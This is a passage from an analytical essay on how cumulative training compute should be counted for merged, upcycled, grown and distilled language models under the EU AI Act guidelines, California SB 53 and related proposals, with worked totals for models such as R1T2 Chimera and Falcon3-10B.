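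The Commission does not explicitly say why it uses two measures. It does say it wants conditions that are simple to check, because so many developers have to work out whether the rules apply to them. A developer can get the narrower figure directly from its own training logs.

The narrower measure is hard to apply to inherited weights because the rule about merged and re-used weights appears only under cumulative compute. Whether a parent's training also updated the parameters of "the model" depends on whether parent and child are the same model. They generally are when the same company made both. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and to include whatever the same provider does to it later. It also lists merging among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. So if one company trains the 7-billion-parameter dense model from the earlier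 example (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and upcycles it (2.2 × 10^22 FLOP), it can hardly avoid adding the two figures, which total just above 10^23 FLOP.

If a second company does the upcycling, the guidelines leave open whether the first company's 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP belongs in the narrower figure. The answer does not necessarily determine whether the model counts as general-purpose, because the 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model below the threshold still counts if it can, exceptionally, do a wide range of tasks competently, and a model above it does not count if it can't.

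### Does a shared base count once or twice?

Paragraph 121 of the guidelines requires a developer who creates a model by merging or averaging weights to include the compute used "to train the combined model weights" in the cumulative total. The same applies to a developer who integrates existing weights in another way, such as by using them to initialise a new model. The paragraph therefore also covers upcycling and growth, since both start from existing weights.

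It does not cover cases where two parents share an ancestor. For the merge of two fine-tunes at 10^23 FLOP each, the total is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP if Base counts once and 1.28 × 10^25 if it counts twice. The EU's upper threshold lies between these totals. The guidelines allow estimates accurate to within 30%, but the larger total is nearly double the smaller one, so this margin doesn't resolve the difference.

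Counting Base once is the better reading. The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for a model's training, and the computers that trained Base performed those operations once. Counting shared training again for each merged model would also inflate the total about tenfold for a developer who averages ten checkpoints of one run. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, but some doubt remains because the text gives no example.

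An outside study for the Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, supports this reading. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who include Lennart Heim of Heim and Koessler, recommend counting a shared base once and then adding the compute used separately for each specialist. For averaged checkpoints, they would count only the compute added between successive checkpoints, which gives the total for the run. They argue that summing every parent's full compute overstates a merge's capabilities, because merging brings diminishing returns, and they worry that overcounting would discourage developers from using a useful technique. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the guidelines do not repeat its advice on shared ancestors.

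Counting compute only once does not lower the total when a developer merges two models that were pretrained separately. If each took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model has a cumulative total of 1.26 × 10^25 and passes the upper threshold during an averaging step that takes less than a second. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Providers can normally predict this because they plan their compute before pretraining. A developer planning a merge can predict it just by looking up the parents' totals.

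### What the Commission changed from its draft

In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office consulted the public on an earlier version of these rules. The consultation document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, differs from the final text in several ways that affect models built from other models.

| Matter | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
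| Compute that suggests a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Examples of inherited compute | Mixtures of experts; parameter initialisation | Merging and averaging weights; weight initialisation |
| New compute that makes a modifier a provider | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 if the original has systemic risk | More than a third of the original's compute |
| Original plus modification above 10^25 FLOP | Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties | No such rule |
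| Large modification by the original developer | Can create a distinct model | Remains the same model |
| Permitted inaccuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | Overall error of up to 30% |

The draft gave the mixture of experts (MoE) as its example of a model made by "combining a number of smaller models". That describes Branch-Train-MiX quite well, since its experts come from separately trained parents. But developers of most MoEs train all the experts together from random weights, so there is no parent compute to add. The Commission replaced the example, which could have led developers to look for inherited compute that didn't exist, with merging and averaging.

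The change made no difference for an upcycled MoE, because its developer has integrated existing weights and must count the parent's training under either version. The draft's wording also left slightly more room for double counting. Developers were to include the compute used to train "the original models", and they could read the plural as an instruction to add up each parent's full history.

Erben and colleagues disagree with both versions on this point. For MoEs built from trained models, and for other models initialised with existing weights, they would count only the parent with the most compute. In their example, a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one MoE. The parents' compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would put the inherited compute at 10^25 FLOP because they see the new model as drawing on abilities that its parts already have.

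For the Branch-Train-MiX model that Nakamura and colleagues tested, the choice makes little difference. Counting only the parent that used the most compute gives 1,975 units of compute, while counting everything once gives 2,175. The gap would be much wider if the parents had been pretrained separately. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could hide compute if a developer combined one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence that this happens or that it would save compute, and they would reconsider if it did.

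Their two rules can overlap and give different counts for the same model. Branch-Train-MiX is both a merge and an MoE initialisation, so developers would count the training compute of every branch under the first rule but of only one branch under the second.

### Weights count, a teacher's training does not

Developers can also transfer what one model has learned to another by distillation, which trains the second model on the first one's outputs. The Commission says developers may leave out the compute used to train the parent model. They may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission reasons may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If the synthetic data is private, the developer counts the forward passes that produced it, but still not the parent model's training.

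The 7-billion-parameter student from the earlier example therefore has a cumulative total of 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP, which excludes the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Base. If Base's developer had published the text for anyone to use, the student's total would drop to 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer who averages two fine-tunes of Base counts all of Base's training compute, although averaging takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for distillation.

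There is a practical case for treating weights and outputs differently. Weights have a definite origin, which a developer who uses them can usually name. Erben and colleagues point out that model-generated data, by contrast, can move easily between training runs, that an auditor can't reliably tell which model wrote a given text, and that nobody knows how to convert an improvement in data quality into an amount of the teacher's compute. They also think a rule should treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it.

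Their proposal is stricter about one form of distillation. If a teacher supplies its full next-token probabilities while the student trains, they would count the teacher's forward passes, since the calculation is part of the student's training loop. They would not count forward passes that produce ordinary reusable text, and they acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

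This doesn't show that weights carry more capability than outputs. A student model can gain much of its teacher's capability from outputs, and a parent's weights can contribute very little after long further training, as when an MoE trained from scratch overtakes an upcycled one. If the purpose of counting is to estimate capability, the exclusion is a compromise based on what auditors can check.

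Some models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, are made by both pruning and distillation. Under the guidelines, the training of the 8-billion-parameter model that Meta pruned counts, because the smaller model keeps some of its weights, but the training of the 70-billion-parameter teacher does not.

### Is testing candidate merges "purely diagnostic"?

The Commission lets developers leave out "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities", and gives evaluations and red-teaming as examples. An evolutionary search for a merge consists almost entirely of evaluations. Akiba and colleagues, however, needed the test scores to produce their Japanese mathematics model, because the scores determined which settings the algorithm tried next and which merged model the team kept.

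Under the Commission's approach to synthetic data, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute used to generate all 100. By analogy, a developer who builds 1,000 merges and keeps one should count the compute used to test all 1,000. A final safety test of the chosen merge would still be purely diagnostic, so it would not count.

The Commission also excludes compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research. This exclusion seems to cover a developer who tries a few blends by hand, looks at the scores and picks a setting. It does not cover an algorithm that does the same automatically, because no human learns from the results. The distinction is odd, but Aguirre draws the same one for the compute causal graph.

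In practice, counting the tests hardly changes the total, because they take so little compute compared with pretraining. If a parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, candidates of the same size would have to process 1.8 trillion tokens in total before the search used 30% as much compute as the parent's pretraining, which is the margin of error the guidelines allow.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

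Under the guidelines, a company that downloads an open model and changes it becomes the provider of the result if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A provider must document the model and publish a summary of the training data, and may also have to assess systemic risks.

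The threshold is relative because larger models need more compute to train on the same amount of data, so a fixed number of operations would allow a lot of further training for a small model but very little for a large one. The Commission also expects a modification that reaches the threshold to involve a significant amount of new data, which is relevant to copyright, and to alter a systemic-risk model in ways its original provider couldn't foresee. It believes few modifications currently reach the threshold.

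A modifier who keeps the model the same size reaches a third of the original training compute after training on a third as many tokens. Base was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the modifier would reach the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP after another 5 trillion. A developer who doubles the number of parameters would reach it after about 2.5 trillion, because each token takes twice as much compute. An upcycled MoE that uses 1.75 times its parent's compute per token would reach it at about 19% of the parent's token count. Growth and upcycling therefore reach the threshold with less data than fine-tuning does, which weakens the Commission's argument that the relative threshold treats all modifications alike.

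If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. Base falls below the upper threshold, so its substitute is the lower number, which is 1/63 of the figure based on its actual compute. A developer who doubled Base's size without being able to estimate its original compute would reach the substitute after training on about 40 billion tokens.

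Merging uses far less compute than any of these limits. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes about 15 trillion times less compute than a third of what Base took. So if neither parent is the developer's own, merging them almost certainly doesn't make the developer a provider. The merged model may still have a cumulative total of 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP or more, but in the EU a high total alone doesn't make whoever produced the weights responsible for it.

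The test assumes a single original, but a merge has at least two. Someone might treat Solver as the original and Coder as part of the modification, and argue that Coder's training counts as compute "used for the modification". For two fine-tunes of Base, the part of Coder's training that Solver doesn't share is only 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of Solver's total. For two models with separate pretraining runs, it would be 100%, and everyone who merged such models would become a provider. That reading is strained, since the person merging the models didn't train them. It also conflicts with the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

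A better argument for holding some developers who merge models responsible is that the aim is to identify significant changes in capabilities, and compute is only an indicator of those. Akiba and colleagues' merged model was far better at Japanese mathematics problems than any of its parents, after a search that took almost no compute compared with pretraining. The change looks significant on that one skill, but the merge used far too little compute to meet the one-third threshold. The Commission could still count such a merge, because the criterion is indicative and it promises to assess cases individually. But the FAQ presents the threshold as if it were the whole test, so a developer who relied on the FAQ would have no reason to check anything else.

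### A model that nobody has to assess

The rule that the Commission dropped from the draft applied to original models just below the upper threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. Under the dropped rule, the AI Office would therefore have given the second company the duties for systemic risk. Under the final text, the second company does not normally become a provider at all, because its modification used 22% of the original's compute.

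The AI Office had a sound reason for the rule it later dropped. The original provider had no duty to assess systemic risks, because its model was below the threshold. If the modifier has no such duty either, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total can reach the market without anyone having assessed those risks. The same could happen if a third party merged two separately pretrained models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each.

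One argument for the final text is that a strict sum would burden anyone who fine-tuned a model just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even though a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is probably not much more dangerous than one at 9 × 10^24. If the original took 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, training it on another 10 billion tokens could be enough to give a small company systemic-risk duties. A rule that applied only when the modification was itself substantial, say at least a tenth of the original compute, would have avoided both problems.

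A modifier that passes the one-third mark becomes a provider, with duties that depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. If the original has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notification.

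### Correcting a total that misleads

The cumulative total creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can contest the presumption by sending the Commission evidence with its notification. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and mentions scaling analyses as one basis for a forecast. A from-scratch equivalent could be part of that evidence. For example, a provider whose merged model had a total of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP could show that the model performs like one trained from scratch with half as much compute.

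The most advanced models used for comparison change over time, which helps such a provider. xAI's Grok 4 took about 40 times as much compute as this merged model. The Commission says it will consider how far a model's total exceeds the threshold, and this model exceeds it by only 26%.

A provider that contests the presumption bears the burden of proof, however, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the provider still has to notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially. A large company can manage this process more easily than a small one, which is a reason to get the count right rather than rely on exceptions.

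The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Under the current rules, this is the only way to classify such a model as having systemic risk when its cumulative compute understates its capabilities, as it did for the grown 7-billion-parameter model from the stacking experiments.

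### The industry's test of joint training

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief counts computation per model, and it treats a system as one model only if the developer trained it end to end, at least in part. If a developer combines several independently trained models and then trains the result further to integrate them, the result is one model and all the computation counts. The Forum counts computation separately for models that merely work together, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter.

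This works well for upcycled models, grown models and merges like Cohere's Command A, because they all go through further training. An untrained merge fits neither description. It is a single network whose parents can no longer be separated, so it isn't a group of models working together, and nobody has trained the merged network itself.

The principle could apply to merges in two ways. If the parents' own end-to-end training is enough, the merge counts as a model and its total includes all of the parents' compute. If the Forum requires training after the combination, the merge has no total of its own, and a developer could report only the figures for the parents. The first reading makes more sense, because people will use the merged network as a single model. The second would let a trivial amount of training double the reported figure. If the parents were pretrained separately, training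 a merged 70-billion-parameter model on one batch of 4 million tokens would raise the figure from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, although that training takes only 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

The Forum does not say whether shared ancestors count once, but another of its recommendations makes the question less pressing for large families of fine-tunes. When several variants of one foundation model pass a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as every six months. A company that produced dozens of merges from the same base in that period would then assess only one. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more. This argument is persuasive for near-copies but less so for specialized models, because the best model overall may not be the one with the most dangerous skill.

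The brief excludes discarded versions, so the developer of a greedy soup counts the training compute for the fine-tunes that went into the average, but not for those it tested and rejected.

### Leaving out parents that anyone can download

In their 2025 paper on cost and compute accounting, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose excluding the compute used to train openly available parent models, except a developer's own recent releases. A company that merges two public fine-tunes of a public base would report almost no compute. If the company had recently released that base, it would have to count the base's pretraining compute.

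One argument for the exclusion is that anyone can already use a public parent model without the merge, and those who trained it are best placed to assess it. A rule that attributes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to a hobbyist also fails to single out the well-funded developers that compute thresholds are meant to identify. The exception stops a company from publishing its base model and then excluding its own pretraining compute as if someone else had trained the model.

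However, a model's abilities don't depend on who trained its parents. Two developers could produce identical weights from the same base and report totals that differ by a factor of many trillions, just because one had released the base. The exclusion also removes compute that contributes to capability. A grown model that starts from a strong public parent may need much less new training to reach a given level, and the reported total would not show why.

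The EU also spares most people who modify someone else's model, but it does so through the one-third test and keeps the parent's compute in the total. This seems preferable, because the total still describes the model and a separate rule decides who is responsible. The proposal by Casper and colleagues uses one number for both purposes. Their version would help developers who can't find out how much compute a public parent took, since they wouldn't need to know.

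### Lowering the threshold for grown models

Pistillo and Villalobos worry about undercounting. If growth lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute, a fixed threshold will miss some models that it would have caught if they had been trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20–76% and propose lowering the threshold for grown models accordingly. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that range gives new thresholds between 8 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^24. They suggest 5 × 10^24 or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24, which correspond to savings of 50% and 80%.

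There is little evidence to support a rule about the largest models. The highest compute savings come from image classifiers and text models with around 100 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Base. Later stacking experiments still found a 35% saving at 7 billion parameters, but nobody has published a comparison near 10^25 FLOP.

Many published savings also leave out the parent's training, whereas the EU's cumulative compute includes it. Lowering the threshold by the full saving and also adding the parent's compute would adjust for the same thing twice. For the BERT model that LiGO grew, the saving is 44.7% without the parent's training and about 32% with it, which would give thresholds of 5.5 × 10^24 and 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. Only the second is right for a cumulative count.

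A single discount also ignores how long the parent trained. If a developer grows a finished open model, the cumulative total may already be too high, and lowering the threshold would add to the error. Pistillo and Villalobos could reply that a regulator who cares most about missing a dangerous model should accept some false alarms, and that a standard discount removes the need for comparison runs. This argument is stronger where a provider can contest the result, as in the EU.

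Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP for all models, because they expect 10^25 to capture more models than the regulator can assess, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the compute counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The total therefore includes the compute used to train inherited weights. If a developer enlarges a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^25 to train it further, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the enlarged model is a frontier model.

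The definition suits models that descend from one original training run. Two fine-tunes of the same base share that run, so the wording favours counting the base once. It gives no guidance for a merge of two separately pretrained models, which has two original runs. Averaging their weights could be a "material modification", but the law counts the computing used for a modification, and averaging uses almost none. A court would have to decide whether the second parent's pretraining also counts.

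SB 53, like the EU, separates the model from the person responsible for it, but its condition is stricter. A frontier developer is somebody who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition. In the example above, a company that did both stages would qualify. A company that took somebody else's weights and added the last 2 × 10^25 FLOP probably would not, even though its model passes the threshold. It would not be a provider under the EU's test either, because it used only 22% of the original's compute. If it had added 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be a provider in the EU but, on this reading, still not a frontier developer in California.

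The narrower scope fits SB 53's aim of regulating the largest companies. The law reserves its most extensive duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. Few people who merge or upcycle open models have revenues close to that.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendment of March 2026, went further than the EU on distillation. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. This approach applies the law to the student without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total, so nobody has to decide how much of that compute the student inherited.

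## What totals do the different counts give for real models?

One merge released in July 2025 can fall into any of three EU categories, depending on the count used. Most other models with usable records stay in the same category, although their totals can differ about sixfold between counts.

Calculating a total requires the size of every parent model and the number of tokens it was trained on, but many developers don't publish the token count. This section omits SOLAR 10.7B and Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model because both descend from Mistral 7B, whose developer hasn't published a token count. It also omits Qwen1.5-MoE, an upcycled model from Alibaba, because too little is public about its training. Muennighoff and colleagues note that several developers who adopted upcycling, including the Qwen2 team, shared only limited information about how they set it up.

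Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion parameters, so its pretraining passes the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP at about 2.3 trillion tokens. The plain sum over the three parents of Sakana AI's merged model counts that pretraining three times, so it passes the threshold at 0.76 trillion. If Mistral 7B was trained on a number of tokens between these two, the merged model's category depends on whether that pretraining is counted once or three times.

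### Five models and their inputs

Two of the five usable models are merges by the German company TNG Technology Consulting. The first combines the reasoning model R1 and the chat model V3-0324, both from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (TNG Technology Consulting, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, 2025). Its successor adds a third parent, R1-0528, a later version of R1 (TNG Technology Consulting, *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera*, 2025). The other three are two grown models, LongCat-Flash and Falcon3-10B, and an experimental upcycled model, OLMo-1B.

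| Model | Published inputs | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| R1T and R1T2 Chimera | Shared base: 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens. R1: 147,000 further GPU-hours | The other parents each had as much further training as R1, starting from the same base. The chips ran as fast as they did for the base |
| LongCat-Flash | 27 billion active parameters on average, about 20 trillion tokens. Parent: half the layers, "tens of billions" of tokens | Parent has 13.5 billion active parameters and 50 billion tokens. Later training stages left out |
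| Falcon3-10B | Parent: 7 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens. Grown model: 10 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | The rounded sizes are exact |
| Upcycled OLMo-1B | Parent: 1.3 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens. MoE: 610 billion tokens | Each token takes 1.75 times as much compute as in the parent |

The Chimeras' shared base is DeepSeek-V3. With the inputs from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its pretraining took

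6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the further training behind R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.788 million for V3. At equal chip speed that is 5.3% of V3's compute, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation, which tends to use chips less efficiently. For R1T2, in units of 10^24 FLOP, the totals are:

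- costliest parent: 3.29 + 0.17 = 3.46
- shared ancestors once: 3.29 + 3 × 0.17 = 3.8
- plain sum: 3 × 3.46 = 10.4

Merging adds almost no compute. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes building R1T without fine-tuning, by processing the stored weights one block at a time. A weighted sum of three parents takes at most three multiplications and two additions per weight, so merging R1T2 needed no more than 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP. That figure counts all 671 billion parameters, rather than the 37 billion active ones, because a merge processes every stored weight. Pretraining had used about 4.9 × 10^12 FLOP per stored weight, which is more than the whole merge needed.

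R1T took only its routed experts from R1 and the rest from V3-0324, so the merge may have involved little more than copying files. The totals include all of R1's further training, even the part that changed weights R1T doesn't use. Leaving that part out would barely change the totals, since all of R1's further training amounts to only 5% of V3's compute.

LongCat-Flash comes from the Chinese company Meituan. By the figures in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), its main run took

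6 × (27 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.24 × 10^24 FLOP.

The parent took about 4 × 10^21, or 0.1% of that. Meituan carried over the parent's learning-rate schedule and its count of training samples, so the 20 trillion tokens may already include the parent's, but the parent's compute is too small for this to affect the total noticeably.

Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024) gives the parameter and token counts for Falcon3-10B, which the Technology Innovation Institute grew by duplicating layers of its 7-billion-parameter model. Training the parent took 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the enlarged model took another 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

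In the OLMo-1B case, training the parent took 6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.56 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the table's assumption, the MoE has about 2.28 billion active parameters, so training it on 610 billion tokens took 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

### The totals

The next table gives all totals in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's thresholds are 0.1 and 10. The brackets show the range for each total, given the 30% error the European Commission accepts in an estimate.

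| Model | New compute only | Costliest parent plus new | Shared ancestors once | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1T2 Chimera | Almost 0 | 3.5 (2.4–4.5) | 3.8 (2.7–4.9) | 10.4 (7.3–13.5) |
| R1T Chimera | Almost 0 | 3.5 (2.4–4.5) | 3.6 (2.5–4.7) | 6.9 (4.8–9.0) |
| LongCat-Flash | 3.2 (2.3–4.2) | 3.2 (2.3–4.2) | 3.2 (2.3–4.2) | 3.2 (2.3–4.2) |
| Falcon3-10B | 0.12 (0.08–0.16) | 0.71 (0.50–0.92) | 0.71 (0.50–0.92) | 0.71 (0.50–0.92) |
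| Upcycled OLMo-1B | 0.008 (0.006–0.011) | 0.024 (0.017–0.031) | 0.024 (0.017–0.031) | 0.024 (0.017–0.031) |

Only the upcycled OLMo-1B has a from-scratch equivalent that an experiment supports. The MoE trained from scratch had just overtaken the upcycled model at the 610-billion-token mark, so the equivalent is slightly below the new compute. It is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or a third of the cumulative total.

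Meituan compared growth with random starting weights, but it shows the result as a loss curve for a smaller model with 6 billion active parameters and gives no figure for the saving. If LongCat-Flash had saved 35%, as the 7-billion-parameter model did in the stacking experiments, its from-scratch equivalent would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A 68% saving would bring it to the upper threshold. The sources for the Chimeras and Falcon3-10B include no comparison with a model trained from scratch.

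### Rankings and categories

The merged models' rank changes the most from one count to another. They come last by new compute, with less than a billionth of the upcycled OLMo-1B's. When shared ancestors are counted once, they come first, though their lead over LongCat-Flash is well within the margin of error. The plain sum gives the merged model R1T2 three times LongCat-Flash's total. LongCat-Flash, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-1B stay in the same order under every count.

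R1T2 is the model that falls in a different category under each count. It is below both EU thresholds if only new compute is counted, between them if shared ancestors are counted once, and above both by the plain sum. The better reading of the guidelines counts shared ancestors once, which puts R1T2 between the thresholds, and the 30% margin is too small to change that.

The plain sum is only slightly above the upper threshold. Three times V3's pretraining is 9.86 × 10^24 FLOP, so the parents' further training must add another 1.4 × 10^23 to reach the threshold. R1's 147,000 hours include 101,000 for R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1. If we exclude those hours and again assume that the other two parents equal R1, the plain sum is 1.002 × 10^25.

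R1T is between the thresholds under every count that includes its parents. LongCat-Flash is between them under all four counts, and the upcycled OLMo-1B is below both. Falcon3-10B is clearly above the lower threshold when its parent is included, but on new compute alone it is only 20% above, which is within the margin of error. None of the five models comes near the American threshold of 10^26.

The choice of count determines whether the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Falcon3 models exceed the EU's lower threshold. The Institute made both by pruning and distillation, with fewer than 100 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model took less than 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP of new training, which is far below the threshold. If it kept weights from the 7-billion-parameter model, which is likely, its cumulative compute is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, over 300 times as much and well above the threshold.

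### How easily an estimate uses up the 30%

Estimating DeepSeek-V3's compute from chip-hours gives 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% more than the 6ND figure. This assumes that its H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100, ran at 50% of peak for 2.788 million chip-hours. A developer who took that utilisation from the guidelines' own examples would be off by more than the guidelines allow. The two methods agree if the chips ran at 33% of peak, which is within the 30–50% range for large training runs given in *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's model database.

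Using the chip-hour figure raises the plain sum for R1T from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the upper threshold. The total for R1T2, counting shared ancestors once, rises to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below that threshold.

The 6ND count for LongCat-Flash's initial training is 3.24 × 10^24 FLOP. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes further training on reasoning and code data, whose amount it gives as "trillions", and then on another 100 billion tokens of long texts. If those stages came to 2 trillion tokens, they would add 10%. 6ND also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which adds about 14% for texts of 8,192 tokens, given two attention blocks in each of the model's 28 layers. Together, these additions would raise the total by 25%, to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That still excludes reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data.

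Even rounding can move a total outside the margin. Muennighoff and colleagues put the final OLMoE, which they trained from scratch, at 3 × 10^22 FLOP, using 1 billion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Their more exact figures of 1.3 billion and 5.133 trillion give 4.0 × 10^22, just outside the margin. The difference doesn't matter for a model this small, but the same rounding could matter for one near a threshold.

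### Where the count decides the upper threshold

The five models show where the choice of count matters today, but most of them are well below 10^25 FLOP. Scaling up the parent while keeping each method's proportions fixed gives the sizes at which that choice would decide whether a model falls in the upper category.

A merged model might combine two fine-tunes of a base trained on 15 trillion tokens, each using another 1% of the base's compute. Training a base with N parameters takes 9 × 10^13 × N FLOP. The plain sum counts the base twice, so it is 2.02 times that figure and reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold when N is 55 billion. Counting shared ancestors once gives 1.02 times the base's compute, which reaches the threshold when N is 109 billion. Between those sizes, the law presumes systemic risk under the plain sum but not under the other count. The invented 70-billion-parameter Base is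 in this range.

The table does the same for four other cases. Sizes are the parent's active parameters, in billions. The last column gives the parent sizes for which the two totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold, even if each is off by 30% in either direction.

| Invented model | First count to reach 10^25 | Last count to reach 10^25 | Counts disagree despite the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
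| Merge of two fine-tunes of one base | Plain sum, at 55 | Shared ancestors once, at 109 | 79–84 |
| Merge of two separately pretrained models | Shared ancestors once, at 56 | Costliest parent, at 111 | 79–85 |
| Upcycled MoE, trained on a quarter of the parent's tokens | Cumulative, at 77 | New compute only, at 254 | 110–195 |
| Grown from a finished parent, in Falcon3-10B's proportions | Cumulative, at 99 | New compute only, at 583 | 141–448 |
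| Grown from a lightly trained parent, in LongCat-Flash's proportions | Cumulative, at 41.6 | New compute only, at 41.7 | None |

(For the merges, new compute alone never gets there at any realistic size, so the table leaves it out.)

The first two rows have nearly the same sizes, but only in the first does the higher count include any compute twice.

In much of the ranges for upcycling and for growth from a finished parent, the parent itself exceeds 10^25 FLOP and so has systemic risk in its own right. It passes that threshold at 111 billion parameters for upcycling and at 119 billion for growth in Falcon3-10B's proportions. The count newly brings a model into the upper category only when the parent is just below that size, from 77 billion parameters for upcycling and from 99 billion for growth. Almost all of these cases are within the margin of error.

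The from-scratch equivalent would also differ from the cumulative total. In the upcycling row, the new compute is 44% of the parent's. If an MoE trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled model by that point, as in OLMoE's experiment, the from-scratch equivalent would be no higher than the new compute.

For a model grown from a lightly trained parent, the error runs in the other direction, with the cumulative total falling below the from-scratch equivalent. If growth saved 35% of the compute for a model with LongCat-Flash's proportions, the from-scratch equivalent would reach 10^25 FLOP with a parent of 27 billion active parameters, while the cumulative total would reach it only with a parent of 41.6 billion.

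### Reading Epoch AI's database

Many people look up compute figures in Epoch AI's database, whose field guide covers 3,731 models. The training-compute column gives a model's total for pretraining and fine-tuning, including the compute for any pretrained base models the developer used as components. A second column gives the compute for fine-tuning alone, which Epoch AI defines as training that the model's developers call fine-tuning or a distinct phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model.

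By those definitions, Falcon3-10B should have 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the first column and 1.2 × 10^23 in the second. Adding the two would count the new training twice. Adding up the first column over several models would also count any training they share more than once. The 7-billion and 10-billion-parameter Falcon models would come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, although training both took only 7.1 × 10^23.

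Epoch AI's field for a model's base accepts only one entry. This suits upcycled and grown models, but R1T2 has three parents. Epoch AI's guide also has no rule on whether to count a base once when several components share it. Counting it once rather than once per parent lowers R1T2's total from 1.04 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The staff may have recorded their reasoning in the notes field beside the figure, though the guide lists notes for 45% of models.

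The guide lists a base for 709 models but fine-tuning compute for only 260, so an empty fine-tuning field doesn't mean the developer did no fine-tuning. The compute column includes the base model's training but the training-time column doesn't, so dividing compute by time for a fine-tuned model would give an impossibly high chip speed.

Epoch AI estimates some compute figures from benchmark scores instead of counting operations. When a developer discloses too little, it may fit curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then find the compute that matches the scores of the model in question. This estimate is closer to a from-scratch equivalent than to a cumulative total, and the two could be far apart for a merged or grown model. Readers can find these entries using the column for estimation method, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of how benchmark scores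 depend on compute.

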